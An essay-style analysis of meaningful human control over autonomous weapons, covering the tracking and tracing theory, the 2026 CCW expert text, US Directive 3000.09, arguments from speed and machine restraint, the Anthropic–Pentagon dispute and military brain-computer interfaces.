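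In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained why human control must be "meaningful". They wrote that hardly anyone accepts a weapon with no human control, but that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any useful sense. Meaningful control also requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

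This list of things that help does not explain what control consists of. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to explain it in a 2018 article. They drew on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control what they do when their actions come from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from a person's mind to a system of people and machines, and derived two conditions for human control.

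Tracking requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. Roughly, if the reason for attacking disappeared, the system would no longer attack.

Tracing requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person who helped design or use it understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The condition takes earlier moments into account for the same reason that we blame a drunk driver for a crash. The driver may have been too drunk to control the car by then, but was sober when they started drinking.

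Suppose State A's engineers set its autonomous fighter to fire whenever a radar locks on to it. A's government wants to assert its claim to the sea without starting a war. The aircraft responds only to the lock and ignores the context needed to interpret it, such as whether B's pilots lock on every week and then fly home. If this lock is only a warning, there is no reason to fire, but the aircraft fires anyway, so it fails the tracking condition.

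The engineers could instead set the aircraft to turn away from a lock, because it has no crew and A can accept losing it. This fits the government's reasons much better, although no person takes part in the manoeuvre. A commander who approves a shot within three seconds because the screen shows a high probability of attack is in the loop, but the commander's own reasons have hardly affected the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account can therefore count a machine acting alone as under human control and a human approval as a failure of control.

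Tracing is harder for A to satisfy. The engineers know how the aircraft classifies radar signals, but they may not know about last month's encounters. The commander knows about the encounters but not why the software rates this one as dangerous, and the minister who approved the patrol may understand neither. Their combined knowledge is not enough, because one of them has to understand the system well enough to answer for what it does. A could train the commander in how the aircraft fails and let him or her refuse to launch it.

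The account does not settle whose reasons should count when they conflict. The commander may want to protect the aircraft while the government wants to avoid a war, which can require opposite responses to the same lock. A weapon could therefore be under its commander's control but not its government's. The government's reasons surely have to come first for a shot that might start a war. The campaign's focus on individual attacks tends to obscure this.

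### The text that experts adopted in September 2026

Diplomats have been writing their own version of human control under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met for 30 days to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

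The wording on human control weakened over those years. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described such control as "needed" to ensure lawful use and listed measures through which states "should" ensure it, but no longer made a weapon illegal for lacking it.

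Under the December list, a human in a responsible chain of command would assess the legal obligations. Users would be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and users could deactivate it in time or rely on a self-destruct mechanism. It would also stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

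The draft's prohibitions added less, because much of their content restated existing law. They covered weapons that nobody could use lawfully, attacks on civilians, and uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and it affirmed that compliance requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The main changes since December were these:

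| | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention | A system capable of doing so, with an exception for a specific group of targets that people have themselves determined |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that use must respect | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
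| Stages | Design, development and use | No references to design and development |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain if lawful use is impossible | Paragraph removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |

The final text dropped the July 2026 draft's requirement that the weapons' functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC complained that the July draft had already dropped the limit to military objects. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

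In den Bosch said he cut the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of a problem with its wording, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. Some states would not accept "shall" in a document that was not a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter to future negotiators, which Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted.

The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch recorded this understanding shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. State A's fighter would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when its orders required human approval for every shot. The exception applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked out the targets themselves, for example a particular formation. If A's commander orders an attack on the one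 fighter now approaching, the exception may apply. It does not apply if the aircraft's orders are to attack any fighter that locks on, since the aircraft then determines which fighter that is.

Supporters of human control disliked the new word order in "control and human judgment", though Israel and others thought the old phrase suggested continuous human supervision. Pakistan's delegate feared that "control" without "human" before it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. In a statement from the same week, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to attach "human" to both words. Norway called the new order "a major concession" but was willing to consider it if the surrounding paragraphs made clear that people must be able to act on their judgements.

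### Two more years of talks

The CCW's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 had to decide whether to turn this text into a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted binding rules, but Russia and the United States opposed them, and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference agreed on "develop" instead.

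The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution the month before calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

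A CCW procedure could get around the consensus rule. According to Stop Killer Robots, any member may propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of members agree, which it puts at 65. Seventy members had expressed support for negotiations by September, so the votes may already exist. But members that have spoken in favor of talks may not vote to begin them against the wishes of the largest military powers, which would be free to stay out of the resulting protocol.

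### Is human control too vague to apply?

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American diplomats have objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term, that IHL doesn't require it, and that states interpret it differently. They are right about the last point. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe lists "significant control", "effective control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement" as possible standards. China insists that autonomous weapons stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. Russia also calls human control important, but wants each state to choose its form and sees no need for new restrictions. Russia and Stop Killer Robots can both endorse human control, so the phrase alone doesn't commit anyone to very much.

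Vague standards can still work, since military lawyers already apply proportionality and "feasible" precautions. The ICRC argues that the listed measures make human control specific enough without fixing a maximum area or flight time, and that they mostly describe what armed forces already do. Tracking and tracing can also be applied clearly in some cases, such as an aircraft that fires at every lock.

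But lawyers interpret the older terms with the help of manuals, court judgments and decades of practice. They have much less of this guidance for human control, and states that dislike the idea will help decide what it means. Pakistan noticed this risk in a draft sentence that let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon would comply with IHL. A government could make that determination in good faith before launch and consider its duty done, whatever the weapon could do afterwards.

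Specific rules would be harder to evade than a requirement for "appropriate" control, which people will argue about for years. In the final week, the chair's proposals left out an explicit limit on the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway wanted to be able to limit how many times a weapon may attack before a person has to authorise more. People could check compliance with such a limit by counting shots. The limit would also give leaders a chance to step in after the first exchange of fire, though it would not prevent the first shot.

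### Does control of weapons reach the decision for war?

Erskine and Miller's complaint that governments regulate weapons but neglect the decision to go to war applies to the Geneva text. Bangladesh's delegate asked for a broad reference to international law, partly to include the law on the use of force. The adopted phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", does not obviously cover the UN Charter's rules on starting a war. Human Rights Watch reads the text even more narrowly, as limited to IHL. A cabinet that went to war because its software wrongly predicted an invasion would break no rule in the text if a person then aimed and fired every weapon.

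Supporters of human control should concede that their proposals do less about AI systems that advise than about those that fight. If country A's commander can stop the aircraft, a war is less likely to start without any human decision. But the commander who makes that decision has no authority to take country A to war.

Even this protection depends on how states read the rules for self-defence. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". On that reading, a commander could authorise the aircraft before take-off to protect itself, and hours later it could shoot down B's fighter without further human approval.

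## The case for machines acting within limits set in advance

Turkey's reading of the Geneva text reflects a broader view that people control the use of force when they choose a weapon's mission, the area it may enter, the kinds of target it may attack and the rules it must follow. On this view, the machine then carries out a decision people have already made. The United States, Russia and Israel defend versions of this view.

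Governments have long controlled distant forces by giving them orders in advance. A submarine may go weeks without contacting headquarters, and its captain acts on orders that officials wrote before it sailed. Supporters of autonomous weapons ask why a machine that keeps to its orders should be considered less controlled than the captain.

The best argument for setting limits in advance is that it allows better decisions. The officials who write state A's orders for its fighter can spend a month consulting lawyers, diplomats and people who know how state B's pilots behave, and testing the orders in simulations. The commander watching the radar lock has a few seconds and a recommendation on a screen. If the aim is considered judgment, the officials are better placed to provide it. They may also have authority that the commander lacks, since a minister can decide that A's aircraft will never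 fire first but cannot supervise every patrol. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking gives this argument some support, since it does not require a person to take part at the moment of action.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

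The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the required judgment is about how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon, and does not mean manual control of it. A commander who studies the situation and decides to launch has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then finds its own targets.

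"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, which makes it difficult to say when anyone has broken the standard. The primer quotes an American government paper from 2018, which says that no single level of judgment suits every context and that the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities carried over from the earlier one.

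Other parts of the directive are firmer. Tests must give confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.

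A new autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If the algorithms, mission, environment or targets change substantially, the weapon must go through the process again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the department must now tell Congress about any waiver.

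Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. Another exemption covers supervised systems that attack "materiel targets" to defend uncrewed vehicles already on operations. An American version of A's fighter might qualify for this second exemption if it used its autonomy only to protect itself while an operator supervised it, though lawyers could dispute whether a fighter with a pilot inside is a materiel target.

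The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, whereas the Geneva text classifies weapons by capability. If A's owners always intended the fighter to wait for approval, it might count as semi-autonomous under the department's policy but not under the Geneva text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in American policy.

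Outsiders have little way to tell how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. No new version had appeared in public by early December, though the department has to report a change only to the defence committees in Congress, within 30 days.

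A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Gallego added that removing people from the process makes it easier to kill and therefore "easier for you to go to war". Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

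A Senate committee had already drafted something like that in its annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The bill would turn the directive's standard and review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would also have to record failures and near misses. In the same bill, the senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so they evidently see limits as a condition for using more autonomous weapons.

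Officials sometimes describe the present policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive regulates weapons that need no further human action once activated. The official may have meant that a person always authorises the mission, but that does not require anyone to be involved after the weapon is activated.

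### Why some governments think existing law is enough

Russia and the United States oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The law of targeting applies to rifles, missiles and autonomous aircraft alike. The argument is that using a weapon that can't comply with this law is already illegal, and that if a weapon can comply, it makes no legal difference how much of the work a machine did.

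Russia argued in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes and by their mental or physical state. If so, a treaty that required close human control might ban the less harmful weapon. Israel has argued in Geneva that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life, including when they design it, test it and plan its use, so the moment of firing should not be the only one considered.

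Shortly before the Geneva experts adopted their text, Turkey said that the text's references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript. It said the references should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also stressed that it has not joined Additional Protocol I and that it accepts the text's obligations only as far as its own legal duties go.

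That last reservation shows a weakness in the argument, because "existing law" differs between states. Israel, Turkey and the United States remain outside the Protocol. The chair of the talks, In den Bosch, told Le Poidevin that other states want new rules because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, which may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does.

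Even if existing law is adequate for choosing targets, it does much less to prevent a war from starting. The UN Charter might forbid A's shot at B's fighter, but it doesn't specify which settings A should give its aircraft. The governments that rely on existing law need another way to keep an autonomous patrol from committing them to a fight, and in practice that means rules of engagement.

### The argument from speed

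Navies accepted automatic defence decades ago because some attacks come too fast for manual defence. A missile skimming the waves may come over the horizon a minute or less before it hits. Once the crew has set it to automatic, Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, can detect such a missile, track it and open fire without a further command. A rule requiring a sailor to approve each burst would get sailors killed. Patriot, a land-based missile defence system, also has an automatic mode, and few governments want to give these weapons up.

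This precedent supports less than people who cite it sometimes suggest. The ship's gun shoots at a missile, which carries no one and is already attacking. The crew is aboard, can switch the gun off, and will probably die if the missile isn't stopped. In the radar lock, the target has a pilot, nobody has fired, and A would lose only a machine. The precedent could justify A letting its fighter shoot down a missile that B had launched at it, but not letting it shoot at B's pilot for switching on a radar.

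A more recent argument concerns jamming. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed weapons. An enemy who cuts it with electronic interference leaves most drones useless. Remote operation is also labor-intensive, since a Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone can take three to six people. *Defining Autonomy* warns that Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. But it is inconsistent about Russia's progress, saying both that no one has fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia is fielding "fully autonomous systems".

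Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College, argue that keeping people in the loop will make a fast war worse. They expect sensors and uncrewed weapons to require decisions faster than people can make them. Officers will then improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting whatever the machine proposes, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer questions reach them. In each case the armed forces can still claim that a human decides, though the machine does. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal machines acting without human intervention are probably inevitable.

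If they are right about how officers behave under pressure, limits set in advance are better than a pretence of approval. But their argument is about a high-intensity war already under way, in which both sides have decided to fight and hesitation gets people killed. Officers on a peacetime patrol face one or two decisions in an afternoon, so they have no queue to clear, and a government that has not decided on war has good reason to want some delay.

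American doctrine is moving towards the faster model. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how its forces select targets, which Bloomberg obtained, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Humans initiate actions under current practice, but the guidance envisages systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them.

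### Britain and NATO reconsider who selects targets

In 2026, British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members were debating similar changes. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

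British and NATO standards might need little rewording to let machines select targets within limits set in advance. As The Cove sets them out, British military policy since November 2024 has called for "appropriate human oversight", within a wider framework that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A government could give up human target selection and still claim to satisfy all three. That is a reason to want the concrete limits on time, area and number of attacks that Norway and the ICRC sought in Geneva.

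As the British official argues, an enemy's use of autonomous weapons may oblige Britain to match their speed in a war, but that alone does not justify letting British aircraft select targets without a human before a war. If both sides remove human target selection from peacetime patrols, a chance meeting becomes more dangerous for both.

### Machines without fear or revenge

The argument from speed is that autonomy is necessary. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the late 2000s that it could also be an improvement, because robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasons that a robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire in doubtful situations where a frightened soldier would shoot, and that it has no desire to avenge dead friends. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the robot's software that would block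 any attack the rules did not permit.

He also pointed to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to the story they already believe. Investigators thought it had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner in 1988. Crew members, who expected an attack, reported that the plane was descending towards them, while the ship's instruments showed it climbing. A machine that compared the altitude readings would not have made that mistake, though it could have made others.

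Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a similar example from the other side of the debate. As a US Army Ranger leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have spotted the contradictions in the reports, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot.

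Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. That seems right for recognising objects, and A's aircraft can probably tell a fighter from an airliner. But it is much harder to tell whether the fighter's pilot is about to attack or merely showing off, and empty skies don't make that easier.

Arkin's point about self-preservation applies especially well to the radar lock. A human pilot who waits to see whether B is bluffing may die, and rules of engagement take that fear into account. A's uncrewed aircraft can wait, and losing it also puts less pressure on A's leaders because there is no crew to rescue. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. The advantage disappears, though, if A's engineers program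 the aircraft to protect itself as a pilot would.

### Could machines judge the case for war better?

Some people extend the argument beyond restraint to the decision to use force at all. Renic (2026) presents their case fairly, then rejects it, in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. The just-war tradition, a body of moral thought about when and how to fight, holds that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. A related principle is that it should avoid limited strikes likely to escalate. Both require estimates of probability, which leaders have been bad at making. They tend to exaggerate their chances of winning and underestimate the losses, and they have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. Software might process more evidence, and do so without emotion.

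Renic finds this optimism "largely misplaced". He doubts that past wars can teach a machine what success is, because success means different things in different wars. Ukraine might succeed by recovering Crimea, by regaining the land it has lost since 2022, or by surviving as an independent state, and a single percentage cannot cover all three. Morale and luck are also hard to quantify. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and misjudged how long their opponents would keep fighting.

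Renic's deeper worry is that good answers to a narrow question will stop leaders from asking a better one. A machine could have correctly predicted NATO's quick military victory in Libya in 2011, but the prediction would not have helped if nobody had asked what would happen to the country afterwards. He also fears that a system offering options for action will make leaders more inclined to act.

Renic's evidence about the false statements that language models produced in 2024 is now dated. His point about the meaning of success would apply even to a much better machine. But human planners made the mistakes in Vietnam and Libya, and leaders could ask a machine about the aftermath of a war as easily as about the battle. Renic gives strong reasons not to let a forecast settle the matter, but leaders could still consult one.

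Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI built to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person whom an AI merely advises. They cite an experiment in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human when told an algorithm had selected them. If the same happens with targets, machine advice might make commanders more callous. The experiment provides no evidence on whether a machine acting alone would choose more compassionately.

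Chinese researchers have tested a machine in the commander's role, but only in simulation. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that a team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for large computer war games. The researchers let it act as supreme commander of the virtual forces and make decisions without human intervention, partly because senior officers had too little time for the many exercises the researchers wanted to run. They gave it the temperament of an experienced general and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a human would.

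The researchers kept the simulated commander in the laboratory, and the Chinese Communist Party's rule that the Party commands the armed forces excludes such a machine from a real chain of command. The project therefore does not show that China intends to delegate decisions on war. But it complicates Arkin's picture, because the designers deliberately copied human weaknesses to make the commander realistic. Designers can therefore give a machine something like the fear or forgetfulness that it naturally lacks.

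### The American push in 2026

Most of these arguments appeared in American policy in 2026. In a January memo, the Pentagon said it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Arms Control Association reported that on 9 January Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

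This led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute's early history. In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. It was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts in March.

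The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

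Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomy than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside such a weapon. Their disagreement was about who may set the limits. The government has since written its position into NSPM-11, which directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

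The law leaves open how far a machine may choose its targets, so permitting "any lawful use" does not limit much. Effective limits then have to come from the directive, the rules of engagement and the testing that supports them. There is a reasonable objection to letting a supplier set the limits instead, since nobody elected it and it cannot see the whole mission.

Evidence on the testing is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI, KJZZ reported in October. Yet four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three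 of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Separately, the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the office that oversees operational testing, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Pentagon wants a new headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should start operating by 1 October 2027, with a commander nominated by 7 January. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create such a command under existing law, although the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need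 legislation. The published mission does not change who may authorise an attack, but it means that more aircraft like A's will be flying and that somebody will have to write their limits.

### What a rival makes of the limits

Officials can specify in advance where an aircraft may fly and what it may shoot at, but not how a rival will interpret its behaviour. Suppose A's officials tell the fighter to hold its course when another aircraft comes near, because they think a steady course looks calm. The fighter stays within every limit, but B's pilot sees that it neither answers the radio nor gives way, and concludes that it is lining up an attack. The tests in Directive 3000.09 might not catch this problem, because they check whether weapons malfunction or hit something their operators did not intend.

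Defenders of autonomy can reply that orders given to people have the same defect. NATO's planners misjudged how Serbian leaders would take the cruise missiles of 1995, although people gave and carried out every order. A pilot ordered to hold course would probably have held it too, and B would have been just as alarmed. No one can write orders that anticipate every reaction, so failing to do so can't be a special reason to reject machines.

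The reply is correct about the orders but leaves out the people who carry them out. In June 1999, after the war in Kosovo, NATO's supreme commander, Wesley Clark, wanted troops to block the runway at Pristina airport to stop Russia flying in reinforcements. The British general on the ground, Mike Jackson, refused, telling Clark he would not start the Third World War for him. Clark's order was within his authority and had a clear military purpose. But Jackson saw how the Russians might respond, and he had time to object and a government to appeal to. A machine given the same order would have blocked the runway unless someone had included an exception in its instructions.

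An officer with discretion may also fire when the government wanted patience. A machine's consistency can help here. If a state announces that its uncrewed aircraft never fire first, and they never do, a rival's pilots may learn to rely on that. But a rival can also exploit consistency by working out what triggers a shot, provoking one on purpose and presenting itself as the victim.

For the disputed sea, the most defensible limits would treat holding fire and opening fire differently. A could let its aircraft turn away, call for instructions or shoot down a missile already in flight, but require a human order before they attack a crewed aircraft in peacetime. These limits depend much less on predicting B, since a needless retreat is easier to undo than a pilot's death. However, they would let B push A's patrols out of the area whenever it liked by switching on a radar. A government that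 cares about its claim to those waters may not tolerate that for long, and would then have to decide before the next take-off how much risk of war the claim is worth.

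## The case for the augmented commander

If people only set limits before take-off, nobody can reconsider when A's aircraft meets B's fighter. A commander following the encounter on a screen may be too slow to help. Some military researchers hope to solve this by connecting the commander's brain to the machine. The commander would still decide, but would receive the machine's information at once and could send an order as soon as they had decided on it.

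Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) spent a year studying machines joined to the human body for the US Defense Department. In *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, they chose four technologies that they considered feasible by 2050 or earlier. Three would improve sight, hearing and control of the muscles. The fourth, a two-way data link with the brain, was the only one they expected to be revolutionary. They predicted that it would let soldiers communicate directly with uncrewed systems and with each other, speed up the flow of knowledge through the chain of command, and eventually dispel the "fog" of war.

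The forecast is not official policy, and it treats the fog of war mainly as a shortage of data. Even with a faster link to the sensors, A's commander would not know what B's pilot means by the radar lock.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work on brain interfaces for years. *Cyborg Soldiers* (Lubell and Al-Khateeb, 2022) describes two DARPA programmes that used sensors outside the skull to record the brain's response to spotting a target. One helped analysts search images and the other helped soldiers notice threats. *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina, 2019) reports that in 2018 DARPA asked for proposals for interfaces that need no surgery and carry information both to and from the brain.

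A popular image for this partnership is the centaur, half human and half horse. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, used it for teams in which human judgement directs the speed, sensors and strength of machines. Macak and Jensen (2017) described the centaur as part of the Pentagon's "third offset strategy", a plan to gain an advantage over rivals by combining people with automation. One of Scharre's examples is a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. According to Sparrow and Henschke (2023) in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the gun could do this unsupervised, but American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. That person has no implant, so a centaur does not need one, and the case for implants depends on what they offer that a screen and a button can't.

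### How a brain interface works

A brain-computer interface records the brain's electrical activity, either through sensors on the scalp or through electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain. Software trained to recognise patterns in this activity converts them into commands. Scalp sensors are safer and easy to remove, but their signal is weaker and muscle activity interferes with it.

With an active interface, the user deliberately produces the brain activity that serves as the command. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) gives the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle with a machine gun. A soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, finds a target, decides to shoot and imagines pushing a button with the right hand. The software recognises the resulting brain activity and fires the gun. The soldier decides before giving the command, as with an ordinary trigger.

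A reactive interface uses a response that the user does not choose to make. In Koecke's version, the soldier sees a new image of the vehicle's surroundings every 200 to 500 milliseconds. When an image contains a target, the soldier's brain produces a characteristic response about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. The software detects this response and fires. According to Koecke, the gun fires before the soldier is conscious of having spotted the target.

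Neither kind of interface lets a commander act as fast as a machine. Image-recognition software can now classify a picture in a few hundredths of a second, contrary to Koecke's claim that the brain reacts to a target much faster than any computer could. Even if decoding took no time, the commander's brain would be the slowest part of the system. Both kinds of interface save the time it takes to move a hand, and the reactive kind also saves the time it takes to decide.

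### What researchers have demonstrated

The most impressive results come from medicine. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, who used an implant at home for nearly two years. The implant let him control a computer and converted his attempted speech into text, getting more than 99 percent of words right in formal tests. He used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, well below normal speaking speed, and judged 92 percent of his sentences to be at least mostly correct. That is reliable enough for conversation, but an army would not accept a system that got one order in twelve wrong.

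People have also flown small drones by thought. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: State of the Art and Trends* (2025) reports that users without implants have steered a real quadcopter in three dimensions by imagining hand movements. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), Willsey, Shah and colleagues describe a person with paralysis who used an implant to control a quadcopter in a game.

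Sending information into the brain is harder. A prosthetic arm can let its user feel how strongly it is gripping, but conveying a machine's assessment of another pilot's intentions as a thought would be much more difficult. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote in 2025 that improving healthy people's thinking with two-way interfaces was still only theoretical.

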